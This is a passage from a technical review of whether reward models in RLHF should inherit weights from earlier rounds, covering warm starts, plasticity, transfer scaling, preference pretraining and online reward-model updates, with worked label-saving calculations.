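This seems to have happened partly because new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already fitted. The Bradley-Terry loss can create the same imbalance. If an inherited reward model already scores the chosen answer in an old pair 3 points above the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of about 0.05. For a new pair with equal scores, the magnitude is 0.5, about ten times as large.

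Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes the inherited weights before training:

starting weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about old examples, so their gradients grow, but the network keeps much of what it learned. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 new images at a time, a λ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as a random start and took much less training time. Shrinking only the last layer didn't close the accuracy gap, so rescaling only a reward model's head probably wouldn't be enough. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) later used 0.4 times the old weights plus 0.1 times a fresh random set across several image networks, though on fixed datasets.

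The gap is probably smaller for reward models. Ash and Adams usually trained until the network had fitted all its data, with 350 passes per stage in one experiment, while reward models often get a single pass. Their fresh networks also started from random weights, whereas a fresh reward model starts from a trained language model, so both options are warm starts to some extent. And when Ash and Adams moved networks from one dataset to another, a warm start often helped if the second dataset was small, as a new batch of preference labels usually is.

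The setting closest to theirs is inheriting the weights and then training repeatedly on all the labels. When training uses only new labels, old pairs don't dilute the new pairs' effect on the gradient, and forgetting is the bigger concern.

Shrinking a language model's weights towards zero could also damage its ability to read text. A gentler version, which Ash and Adams didn't test, would move the inherited backbone part of the way back to the original language model:

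starting weight = language model weight + λ × (old reward model weight − language model weight)

If a weight was 0.50 in the language model and 0.54 in the old reward model, a λ of 0.6 gives 0.524. The original method would reduce it to 0.324 before adding noise. In this version, a λ of 1 keeps the inherited backbone unchanged and a λ of 0 gives a fresh start, and developers can test values in between. With a low-rank adapter, they only need to multiply the correction by λ.

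### Loss of plasticity

After very long training, networks can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, which is a loss of old knowledge, it shows up as slow progress on new data.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether repeated training makes language models worse at learning a new language. Their models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. The smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle. Larger ones improved at first and declined later.

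The number of language blocks before the decline grew roughly as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to a model three times larger than any they tested.

Reward model training uses far fewer tokens. Five rounds of 10,000 comparisons, each with two 500-token texts, contain 50 million tokens, or 1/36,000 of 1.8 trillion. Token counts are only a rough guide here, because preference training uses a different loss and often a different learning rate. Still, if the model loses plasticity, most of the loss probably comes from the language model's pretraining, and a new reward model started from the same language model would have the same problem.

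Which language model is used may therefore matter more than whether the weights are inherited. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining with stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, produced language models that gained more from later fine-tuning. A simple test for a reward model is to train the inherited version and a fresh one on the same new batch and compare how quickly their held-out losses fall. Internal measurements are less reliable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that weights tended to grow and some units became almost inactive, but neither change consistently matched the decline in learning.

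### When the training loss changes

Inheriting weights can fail abruptly if the new round uses a different loss function. The clearest example comes from robotics, where people compare short clips of a robot's movements. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model to imitate 50 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm pressing a button. They then continued training it on preference labels, which meant switching from a mean squared error loss to the Bradley-Terry loss.

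At the switch, the gradients fell almost to zero and the reward model stopped changing. The robot's success rate stalled at 20%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to differences in scale and direction between the two losses' gradients. An output function stuck near its maximum or minimum could produce the same symptom, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, developers can detect the problem by looking for tiny gradients while the loss is still high, because a reward model that had finished learning would also have a low loss.

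This switch wouldn't arise if a language reward model used the Bradley-Terry loss in every round, but it could if a team moved from numerical ratings to comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues trained separate reward models on the two kinds of data, so their results don't show what happens when a model trained on one kind is then trained on the other.

Cao and colleagues' alternative leaves the old reward model unchanged and trains a second network to correct it:

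total score = prior score + learned correction

The second network receives the robot's situation, its action and the prior score, and outputs a correction between −1 and 1 that is added to the prior score. Suppose the prior gives A 0.3 and B 0.6, but people prefer A. Corrections of +0.5 and −0.2 bring the totals to 0.8 and 0.4, which puts A ahead. The corrections can change the gap between two actions by at most 2, so they can't reverse a prior gap of 3. Developers therefore have to keep the prior on a suitable scale.

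This method reached 100% on the button task with the same imitation-based prior that had stalled at 20%. Cao and colleagues also tested priors from hand-written rules and from code generated by GPT-5. With each of the three kinds of prior, the method learned faster across eight simulated tasks than PEBBLE, an established method that learns its reward from preferences without such a prior. A program supplied most of the preference labels.

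The method also did better than the baselines when labels were scarce or wrong. When the researchers cut each batch from 50 labels to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with hand-written or generated priors stayed at 85% or higher. With 10% of labels reversed on the button task, success was 98.8% with the hand-written prior, 91.3% with the generated one and 46.5% with the imitation-based one, against 16.0% for a baseline without a prior. In a small test with 400 labels from five human volunteers, the method again learned faster than PEBBLE.

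These results support using prior knowledge more than they support inheriting a preference model. The imitation-based prior, which is the most similar to an old reward model, was the weakest of the three on most of the robot-arm tasks without images. The direct comparison between fine-tuning a prior and adding a correction also covers only one task, in which the loss changed.

For a language project, the prior could be the previous round's reward model, with a small correction network trained on the new labels and added to its score. Removing the correction would recover the old scores exactly, so the old preferences would remain stored, but a large enough correction could still outweigh them in the total score. Each answer would also have to pass through both networks, and adding another correction every round would steadily increase the compute needed for scoring.

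### When the base model changes

Developers may eventually replace the language model their policy is built on. The old reward model's weights may then have the wrong shape, or fit a tokenizer that the new model doesn't use. Even if the old reward model still runs, keeping it can hurt the policy. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can perform significantly worse when its reward model comes from a different lineage, despite that reward model scoring well on a benchmark.

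The most direct solution is to train the new language model on the stored labels. Ahrabian and colleagues provide strong evidence that the same labels can train different models. They trained 40 chat models, ranging from 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters, on the same public preference data. Within each size group, replacing the popular Llama 3 model with the best alternative improved results on RewardBench, a test of reward model accuracy, by 3% to 14%. A project that keeps an old base model just to reuse its reward model's weights could miss a gain of that size.

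The version of the base model can matter too. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Ahrabian and colleagues measured an average score of 72.9 when they started from the original pretrained version and 84.2 from a version fine-tuned on example answers. Later alignment training reduced performance by 3–5%. Ouyang and colleagues, however, had found similar results from several starting versions of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, so developers have reason to test the available versions before choosing one.

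Stored labels cover only earlier policies' answers, but the old reward model can label new pairs from the new policy. It uses its own tokenizer, so the new reward model can have a different architecture. The old model's predicted probability is more useful than just its choice of winner. If it gives answer A a 69% chance of being better, the new model can learn a reward gap of 0.8 instead of treating A as certainly better. This works best after developers have calibrated the old model's scores against human labels.

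Shi and colleagues did something similar between restarts, although with the same base model. The old reward model may also pass on its mistakes, especially on answers unlike those it trained on. Finding errors that both reward models share requires some human labels on the new policy's answers.

When the two language models are closely related, developers can also try to transfer the change in weights:

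new reward model = new language model + (old reward model − old language model)

If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.54 during preference training, and the same weight is 0.47 in the new language model, adding the change of 0.04 gives 0.51. The head has no counterpart in the language model, so developers copy its old weights. If they used an adapter, they load the old adapter and head onto the new language model.

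This calculation requires matching shapes, but that isn't enough for it to work. If the new language model is a further-trained version of the old one, each weight probably still has a similar role. If the two models started from different random weights, weights in the same position can have unrelated roles, and adding the old change may only do damage. Developers can check by testing the transferred model on held-out pairs before training it. If its accuracy is close to 50%, they have lost little and can go back to the stored labels.

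## How many new labels inherited weights can save

Inherited weights lower the cost of labelling only if they let the reward model reach a given accuracy with fewer new labels than a fresh start would need. The saving at accuracy a is

labels saved = n_fresh(a) − n_inherited(a)

where the two terms are the numbers of new labels that each option needs to reach a. Suppose a fresh start needs 20,000 new labels to rank 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and an inherited model needs 12,000. The saving is 8,000 labels, or 40%.

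The number of new labels saved depends on the baseline. Here, as in the earlier case of a developer who must delete each batch, the baseline is a reward model trained on the new labels alone, without inherited weights.

The saving also depends on the target accuracy. An inherited model might rank 66% of pairs correctly before it has seen any new labels, so a team that only needs 65% would need no new labels. At higher targets the two learning curves may meet, which reduces the saving to zero. If there is a warm-start gap, the curves may cross, making the saving negative. The test set has to consist of pairs of the current policy's answers and be large enough to distinguish two nearby curves.

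Most experiments compare the accuracy of models with and without inherited weights at the same number of new labels, so they don't measure how many labels the weights save. Converting the accuracy gain into labels saved requires knowing how fast accuracy rises with more data. If every doubling of the labels adds 2 points, a 2-point gain saves 10,000 labels when measured at 10,000 and 100,000 when measured at 100,000.

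### What an old estimate is worth

The possible saving depends heavily on how much preferences have shifted. A calculation with one unknown number illustrates why, though its values are invented.

Suppose a reward model has to learn just one thing, such as how strongly people prefer shorter summaries. Each label gives a noisy reading of that number, with variance s². The average of n new labels then has an error variance of s²/n. An old estimate from n0 labels has its own noise, s²/n0, plus an error because the number has changed since. If the typical size of the change is d, this adds d². The old estimate is worth as many new labels as would give the same error:

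s²/n = s²/n0 + d², so n = s² / (s²/n0 + d²)

With s² = 1 and n0 = 10,000, the old estimate is worth 10,000 new labels if nothing has changed, 5,000 if d is 0.01, and about 385 if d is 0.05.

These shifts are small. With s² = 1, d is measured in units of the spread of a single label. A yes-or-no label has a spread of at most 0.5, so a d of 0.05 means the share of people who prefer the shorter summary has moved by at most 2.5 percentage points. That shift removes 96% of the old labels' value. More old labels would barely help, because their value approaches s²/d² as n0 grows, which is 400 in this case.

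Developers get the full value of the old estimate only if they weight it correctly when combining it with the new labels. If the old estimate is worth m new labels and they have n, its best weight is m/(m + n). Plain fine-tuning doesn't calculate this weight, so how much of the old estimate remains depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Suppose developers collect 10,000 new labels, and each training step moves the estimate 1% of the way toward the average of the new labels. One pass in batches of 64 takes about 156 steps, after which the old estimate still has a weight of 21%.

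| Preference shift d | Best weight for the old estimate | Labels saved with the best weight | Labels saved with a weight of 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.7% | 385 | −4,300 |

The same training run achieves only half the possible saving in the first row and does harm in the last, where the inherited estimate is only as accurate as a fresh one from 5,700 labels, although the developers paid for 10,000. In general, inheriting helps as long as the old estimate's weight is less than twice the best value. That limit is 100% when nothing has changed and 7.4% when d is 0.05.

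The upper limit of 100,000 labels in the earlier five-round example assumed that nothing changed between rounds. If preferences instead shift by 0.01 after every round, and developers always use the best weight, the inherited estimate is worth 5,000 labels in round 2, 6,000 in round 3 and just under 6,200 in each later round. The total saving is about 23,000 labels, or about 1,500 if the shifts are 0.05. The labelling time saved would fall from 3,000 hours to about 700 with the smaller shift and 46 with the larger one. The calculation treats each shift as independent of the last. If preferences keep moving in the same direction, old labels lose their value faster.

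A real reward model learns many preferences at once, and they probably don't all change together. People's dislike of a summary that contradicts the original post is unlikely to change much between rounds, but the length they prefer might, especially if the instructions to labelers change. Inherited weights could then save many labels in teaching the model to penalize contradictions, but require extra labels to correct what it learned about length.

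### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of saving for language models. They pretrained some models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code, and trained others on Python alone from random weights. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. The effective data transferred, D_T, is that amount minus the Python the fine-tuned model used. It is the label saving defined above, with characters of code in place of labels and loss in place of accuracy.

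When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, not counting embeddings. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 142 million characters of transferred data, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's plot of a similar case shows about 1,000 times, so the fit can be off by a factor of two. With ten times as much Python, the transferred data grows by only about half, and the ratio falls to 72. Pretraining therefore helps most, relative to the amount of new data, when that amount is small.

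Pretraining saved more data when its source was closer to the target. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the English text with code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the same small model and 300,000 characters of Python, these values give a saving of about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as from English alone.

A fresh reward model already starts from pretrained weights, so it has most of the benefit that Hernandez and colleagues measured. Inheriting an earlier reward model's weights can add only what that model learned from its preference labels, so we shouldn't expect it to cut the number of new labels needed several hundredfold.

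The formula also stops working when data is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it where the fine-tuning data was at most a tenth of what a model needs to reach 99% of its performance with unlimited data. Beyond that, pretraining could do harm. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python, and small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data needed for near-best performance. This effect resembles the warm-start gap in image classifiers. Hernandez and colleagues call it ossification. They didn't investigate whether better tuning would have prevented it, and they thought large models might behave differently.

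They tested only one target, Python, and only next-word prediction. They say it is unclear how far the findings carry over to supervised or reinforcement learning, and reward modelling is a supervised task. The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining, which for an inherited reward model means the number of labels it was already trained on. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes both pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data, but it too studies transfer between language datasets.

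Hernandez and colleagues' method of measurement is more useful here than their coefficients. They give human preferences between summaries as an example of expensive data, and suggest fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of an existing dataset before deciding whether to collect more. A team with a new batch of labels could train the inherited and fresh reward models on the same fractions of that batch and plot each model's performance against the number of labels. The horizontal distance between the two curves is the number of labels saved.

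### Preference pretraining

Nobody seems to have published those curves for a language reward model that inherits the previous round's weights. The nearest experiments use preference pretraining in place of a previous round.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, using 8.3 million pairs built from public data. In the pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the answer with more votes counted as better, with a bonus for an answer the asker had accepted. Other pairs came from Reddit comments and from Wikipedia, where a passage counted as better after an editor had undone vandalism to it.

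The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and on five datasets of ethical judgements. Preference pretraining clearly improved accuracy in models above roughly 1 billion parameters when they were fine-tuned on 500 pairs, and improved it less when they were fine-tuned on 5,000. Smaller models didn't seem to benefit.

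The one-number calculation predicts this shrinking gain, because an old estimate worth a few hundred labels adds a lot to 500 new ones but little to 5,000. But the pretraining data was only loosely related to the later tasks, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much weights from a previous round of the same project would help.

In follow-up experiments, pretraining with the standard preference loss alone was a poor way to prepare weights for reuse. Models pretrained this way did better than unpretrained ones when they had few fine-tuning samples, but fell behind as the number grew. Adding a second loss, which trained the model to predict the text of the better answer, made the benefit consistent. Training on the second loss alone had roughly no effect. Askell and colleagues suggest that the preference loss on its own teaches superficial features such as length, and that predicting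 the text makes the model learn something more substantial.

Ordinary reward models train on the preference loss alone, so their weights are closer to the version that fell behind. An inherited reward model has an advantage, though, because length may predict preferences in much the same way from one round to the next, and relying on a superficial feature does less harm when it also predicts the new labels. Relying on it becomes a problem if the policy has learned to exploit it.

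The form of the comparisons also mattered. Askell and colleagues converted each ranked pair into two simpler ones. If A beat B, A marked "good" should score higher than A marked "bad", and B marked "bad" should score higher than B marked "good". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on these cruder comparisons were about 5 points more accurate than models pretrained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the difference was 2 points. Their explanation is that a model pretrained on rankings has to rearrange its detailed scores if the new task ranks things differently.

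Researchers tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. They pretrained models on versions of the order in which they had swapped 10, 40, 160 or 640 random pairs of symbols, which moves roughly 3%, 11%, 38% and 85% of the symbols. They then fine-tuned each model on the correct order. The more scrambled the first order was, the more samples the model needed to learn the correct one. With enough scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

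This is the closest thing to a controlled test of preference shift. It involves no language or noise, but it confirms that old preferences can increase the number of new labels needed as well as reduce it. It also favours inheriting weights in the usual case, because consecutive rounds of one project should resemble the lightly scrambled orders more than the heavily scrambled ones. Askell and colleagues likewise conclude that the best pretraining data would closely resemble the final dataset. They recommend the cruder pairs because such data is rarely available, but after the first round of RLHF it usually is available.

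Transfer may also depend on who wrote the answers. The researchers also tried replacing the worse human comment in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model. Training on these pairs transferred significantly better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summary comparisons, both of which contain model-written text, but had mixed effects on the ethics tasks. A previous reward model has usually learned from a policy's answers, and the next batch of labels covers answers of the same kind.

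### From 7,000 labels to 800,000

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated preference pretraining on a larger scale. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models on three public preference datasets with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, and compared them with models that had not been trained on the Stack Exchange pairs.

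PPE-MBPP tests whether a reward model prefers a correct program to an incorrect one. With 7,000 labels, forum pretraining raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this test from 70.50% to 78.76%. With 100,000 labels, pretraining raised accuracy from 75.02% to 79.46%, and with 800,000, from 82.28% to 82.39%, which is practically no gain.

Results on the other tests are less consistent. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the paper's 18 reward model tests and the number of tests on which the pretrained model did worse. The average is calculated from the published scores and counts each test equally.

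| Fine-tuning dataset | Approximate number of labels | 72B model: average change | 72B model: tests that fell | 7B model: average change | 7B model: tests that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | +3.3 points | 1 | +2.6 points | 3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | +1.4 points | 5 | +1.2 points | 4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | +0.3 points | 7 | +1.3 points | 1 |

For the larger model, the gain from pretraining shrank steadily as the number of labels grew, and at 800,000 labels the pretrained version was worse on 7 of the 18 tests. Pretraining lowered the model's accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics questions from 87.81% to 86.20%, and on the chat questions from 85.66% to 84.50%. The smaller model gained about as much from pretraining at 800,000 labels as at 100,000, so the number of labels alone doesn't explain the larger model's shrinking gain. The three datasets also differ in their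 prompts, answers and annotators, any of which could affect how well forum votes transfer.

For the same reason, these results don't directly show how many labels pretraining saves, but they allow a rough comparison. Without forum pretraining, the 72-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs beat the one trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs on 5 of the 18 tests. With pretraining, the 7,000-pair model beat the unpretrained 100,000-pair model on 16 of the 18. On these tests, 15 million free comparisons made up for having 93,000 fewer labels, though they might not have if all the labels had come from one source.

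The number of labels saved by pretraining can grow even as the gain in accuracy shrinks. If every doubling of the labels added 2 points of accuracy, a gain of 3.3 points at 7,000 labels would be equivalent to adding about 15,000 labels, and a gain of 0.3 points at 800,000 would be equivalent to adding nearly 90,000. The second figure is uncertain because a gain that small could easily be noise, but the example shows why accuracy at a fixed number of labels is a poor measure of what pretraining saves.

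Some of the falls probably reflect a difference in standards. As the models trained on more forum data, they were less influenced by length and formatting and tended to pick shorter answers, but some of the people and models who judge chat answers prefer longer ones. Scores on tests of deliberately flawed answers improved with more forum data, while scores on tests of general human preference soon stopped improving or got worse. In the earlier calculation, d is larger for chat preferences than for spotting errors, and more forum votes can't make up for that.

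This experiment also differs from inheritance mainly in where the data came from. The forum set was about 2,000 times the size of the smallest fine-tuning set, but it recorded what visitors to Stack Exchange thought of each other's answers. A previous reward model may have learned from only tens of thousands of labels, but its labelers answered nearly the same question as the new ones. A small source can easily be worth more than a large one if it is closer to the new data. In the one-number example, 15 million labels with a shift of 0.05 are worth 400 new labels, while 10,000 with a shift of 0.01 are worth 5,000. Nobody knows the real shift d for either source, so the forum results give neither an upper nor a lower limit on what inheritance would save.

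### Text without labels

The first stage of training doesn't need human preferences. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut passages of mathematical web text in two and trained reward models to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages. In a batch of 32 passages, each opening has 1 true continuation and 31 false ones, so the batch yields 992 comparisons.

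After training on 11 million tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2. It gained up to 16.1 points on the mathematics questions and 5.4 on safety, which the training text didn't cover. When the researchers cut the text only between sentences, the overall gain was just 0.8 points. They think the batches then contained passages that were less closely related, which made the wrong continuations easy to reject.

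These gains are relative to the same language model with an untrained scoring head, so they show what the model learned from the text, but not how many human labels the text could replace. Measuring that saving would require fine-tuning two models on human labels, one already trained on the text and one not, and comparing them.

One of Fan and colleagues' checks shows why the second model is necessary. They used their reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics. The policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the best of their reward models, and to 39.9% with the same reward model before any training on the text. Training on the text therefore accounted for about 2 of the 15 points, though without the second model one might have credited it with all of them.

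### Choosing which old labels to use

A project's old preference data resembles the next round's data more than public text does, but some of it may be irrelevant. In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) tried to pick out the relevant parts. They trained a model on about 849,000 preference pairs to turn each pair into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pairs that reflect similar preferences. They then compared a large pool of old pairs with 4,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and selected the closest 80,000. They trained a reward model first on the selected pairs and then on Anthropic's.

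| First stage of training | Llama 3: helpfulness | Llama 3: harmlessness | Mistral: helpfulness | Mistral: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.52% | 71.84% | 62.31% | 63.32% |
| Random old pairs | 71.23% | 72.41% | 61.84% | 64.30% |
| Pairs matched by an ordinary language model | 73.01% | 73.53% | 62.91% | 65.31% |
| Pairs matched by LRHP | 75.09% | 75.82% | 65.89% | 67.68% |

Random old pairs improved accuracy by less than a point, and in one case slightly reduced it, while well-matched pairs improved it by about 3.6 to 4.6 points. When *LRHP* tested between 10,000 and 100,000 selected pairs with the Llama model, 80,000 gave better policies than 100,000, presumably because the last 20,000 were a worse match.

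These results support the idea that how closely the old preferences match the new ones matters more than how many there are. They also resemble inheritance more than the forum experiments do, because the first stage used existing preference data for language models, much of it for similar tasks. But an inherited reward model has already learned from every old label. Developers can't remove the 20,000 irrelevant ones after training, so they can select the relevant labels only if they have kept the data.

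The experiment measured accuracy, not labels saved, and the number of labels the method needs is hard to determine. The model that selected the pairs had trained on data that included Anthropic's dataset, so the selection drew on more target labels than the 4,000 used for matching. A team with only 4,000 labels for a new task might not be able to select pairs as well.

### Savings on robot tasks

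Robotics researchers have measured the number of labels more directly, because a simulator can supply as many preferences as they need. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on earlier tasks using meta-learning, which is designed to help a model adapt quickly to a new task. They tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, some of which had taken earlier methods up to 50,000 simulated comparisons to solve. The new method generally performed as well with a twentieth as many, which would be 2,500 in the most demanding cases.

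This is a saving as defined above, but measured by task performance instead of accuracy. It is also the largest saving here, and reusing a language reward model would probably save less. The simulated judge followed the task's true reward function, so its labels had none of the disagreement that limits human labels. Meta-learning also chooses weights specifically as a good starting point for further learning, while a previous round's reward model was trained only to score that round's answers.

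Hejna and Sadigh also describe a difficulty that RLHF shares. The robot keeps learning while the labels come in, so the data changes, and so does the reward function that best fits it. For example, the robot may have to learn to grasp a block before anyone can compare ways of moving it. Similarly, a language policy may have to start producing mostly correct answers before labelers can say much about their style, and the old reward model was trained on few comparisons of that kind.

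Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used labels that took less effort to collect. A simulated robot made 50,000 random movements, and the researchers gave each one the lowest possible reward, assuming that random movements are almost always bad. They trained the reward model on these labels before asking for any preferences. They also gave the movements to the robot's learning algorithm and let it practise briefly, so that the first preferences would cover new behaviour. They call the whole procedure Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP).

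Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved either the final performance or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 comparisons. It made no significant difference in the other 13, although with five runs per comparison a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Because every method got the same number of preferences on a given task, the results don't show how many labels SDP saves. They also don't isolate the effect of the reward model's starting weights, since the robot had a head start too.

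Cao and colleagues found that a reward model stopped learning in their button task when they switched it from a mean squared error loss to a preference loss. SDP makes the same switch in the preference experiments without a general failure, so the change of loss can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that SDP's first stage teaches the reward model only that random movements are bad, which leaves the preferences to determine how it ranks everything else.

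An old reward model has already learned to score both good and bad answers in detail. It therefore provides more information than SDP's random movements, but there is also more to correct if the standard has shifted. For language models, DeepMind has reported a tenfold saving in labels with a reward model that it kept updating as the policy trained, but it changed several other parts of the system at the same time.

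## Updating one reward model while the policy trains

Developers can reuse a reward model's weights as often as they like. If they update the model after every small batch of labels, the rounds merge into one continuous run in which the reward model and the policy train together. DeepMind's tenfold saving comes from such a system. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three other ways of organising the training.

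All four started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human labelers. It scored both answers, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picked the winner at random with that probability, so its labels were noisy. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts and collected one label per prompt, in batches of 64. They judged each policy by its win rate, the average probability over 1,000 held-out prompts that the simulated labeler would prefer its answer to the starting model's.

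| Version | How the reward model trains | Who writes the labelled answers | Which answers the judge compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | One run over all the labels | The starting policy | A random pair |
| Periodic | Fresh start every 400 batches, on all labels so far | The policy from the previous period | A random pair |
| Online | One step per batch, from the previous batch's weights | The policy as it stood after the previous batch | A random pair |
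| Online, guided by uncertainty | As in the online version | As in the online version | The pair with the most uncertain outcome |

One batch of the online version goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The judge compares two of the 16, picked at random.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains on the two answers the judge compared and on the two that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest.
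5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts, which the judge never sees, and trains on the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring ones.

When the policy trains on a pair of answers, the signal for each answer is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats the other, minus one half. If A has a 69% chance of winning, A gets +0.19 and B gets −0.19. The online versions add a small positive constant to every signal, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. A nudge of 0.01 would change the signals to +0.20 and −0.18. Without the nudge, the online method improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both gave worse policies than the nudge.

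The fourth version also estimates how uncertain the reward model is. It adds 100 small networks on top of the backbone, each with different random starting weights, and each predicts which answer will win. Their predictions should vary more when past labels give less evidence about which answer is better. The judge then compares the two answers for which the predictions vary most. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral." They varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on that pair would have given the reward model almost no new information.

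### The cost of starting afresh more often

The 200,000 prompts are enough for seven full periods of 400 batches each, which produce 179,200 labels in total. The periodic version trains its first reward model on 25,600 labels, its second on 51,200, and its seventh on all 179,200. Counting repeats, it trains on 716,800 labels across the seven models. The online version trains on each label once, for a total of 179,200, a quarter as many.

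Shorter periods keep the labels closer to the policy's current answers, which Asghari and colleagues say improves the policy. But if the reward model starts afresh each period, the amount of training grows quickly as the periods get shorter. Starting afresh after every batch would mean training on about 251 million labels in total, counting repeats, 1,400 times as many as in the online version, so inheriting the weights is the only practical option at that pace.

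Even so, the online version probably uses more compute overall, because generating and scoring its extra answers takes more than it saves on training the reward model. It generates 32 answers for every label, or about 5.7 million over the seven periods. The periodic version generates two answers for each label and two more for each prompt used in policy training, or about 1.8 million in total. Both versions train their policies on roughly 1.4 million answers.

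### Where the tenfold saving comes from

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided version matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This is a more than tenfold saving in the sense defined earlier, measured by the quality of the policy. However, this compares the methods in the first and last rows of the table, which differ in almost every way.

In the offline version, every label is about the starting policy's answers, so the reward model learns little about the better answers that the policy writes later. The uncertainty-guided version gets labels on those better answers as they appear. It also trains its policy on the best and worst of 16 answers instead of a random pair, uses the nudge, and chooses more informative comparisons. Inheriting the old weights makes the frequent updates practical, but any gains from these other changes don't come from reusing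 the weights. The offline reward model also carries its weights from one batch to the next, as any network does. The online version differs mainly in that the answers change during training.

Choosing which comparisons to label can save labels even when the policy never changes. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model. They reached high performance with far fewer labels when they used uncertainty estimates to pick the comparisons. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on this kind of selection at two- to fivefold. If those gains carried over and multiplied with the gains from the other changes, the other changes together would account for another two- to fivefold gain.

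Comparing the periodic and online versions is the closest thing here to a test of inheriting weights, because neither version uses uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Both beat offline training, but Asghari and colleagues show the gap between the two only in a plot, without numbers. The newsletter review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also concludes that both help, but less than the uncertainty-guided version.

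Even an exact figure for that gap wouldn't isolate the effect of reusing the reward model's weights, because the two versions differ in other ways. The periodic version restarts the policy as well as the reward model, and its policy changes once every 25,600 labels, compared with every 64 in the online version. Only the online policy has the nudge, and it also gets more training. After seven periods it has had 5,600 updates, while the periodic policy has had at most 2,800 since its last restart.

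The simulated judge also leaves out one of the main risks of inheritance, because its standard stays the same from the first batch to the last, while people's standards may drift over the months of a real project. The same judge supplies the labels and measures the win rate, so the experiment can't detect a policy that scores higher with the judge than it would with people.

Asghari and colleagues go on to predict a thousandfold saving, in which 1 million labels would match offline training on 1 billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the formula

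win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and extended both curves. The offline curve has to continue to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts.

The prediction also depends heavily on b, which sets how quickly losses become rarer as labels accumulate. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, the uncertainty-guided method's b must be about 2.2 times the offline method's. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold. The 10-fold saving is much better supported, though it also relies on one judge and one policy size.

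### What the weights leave out

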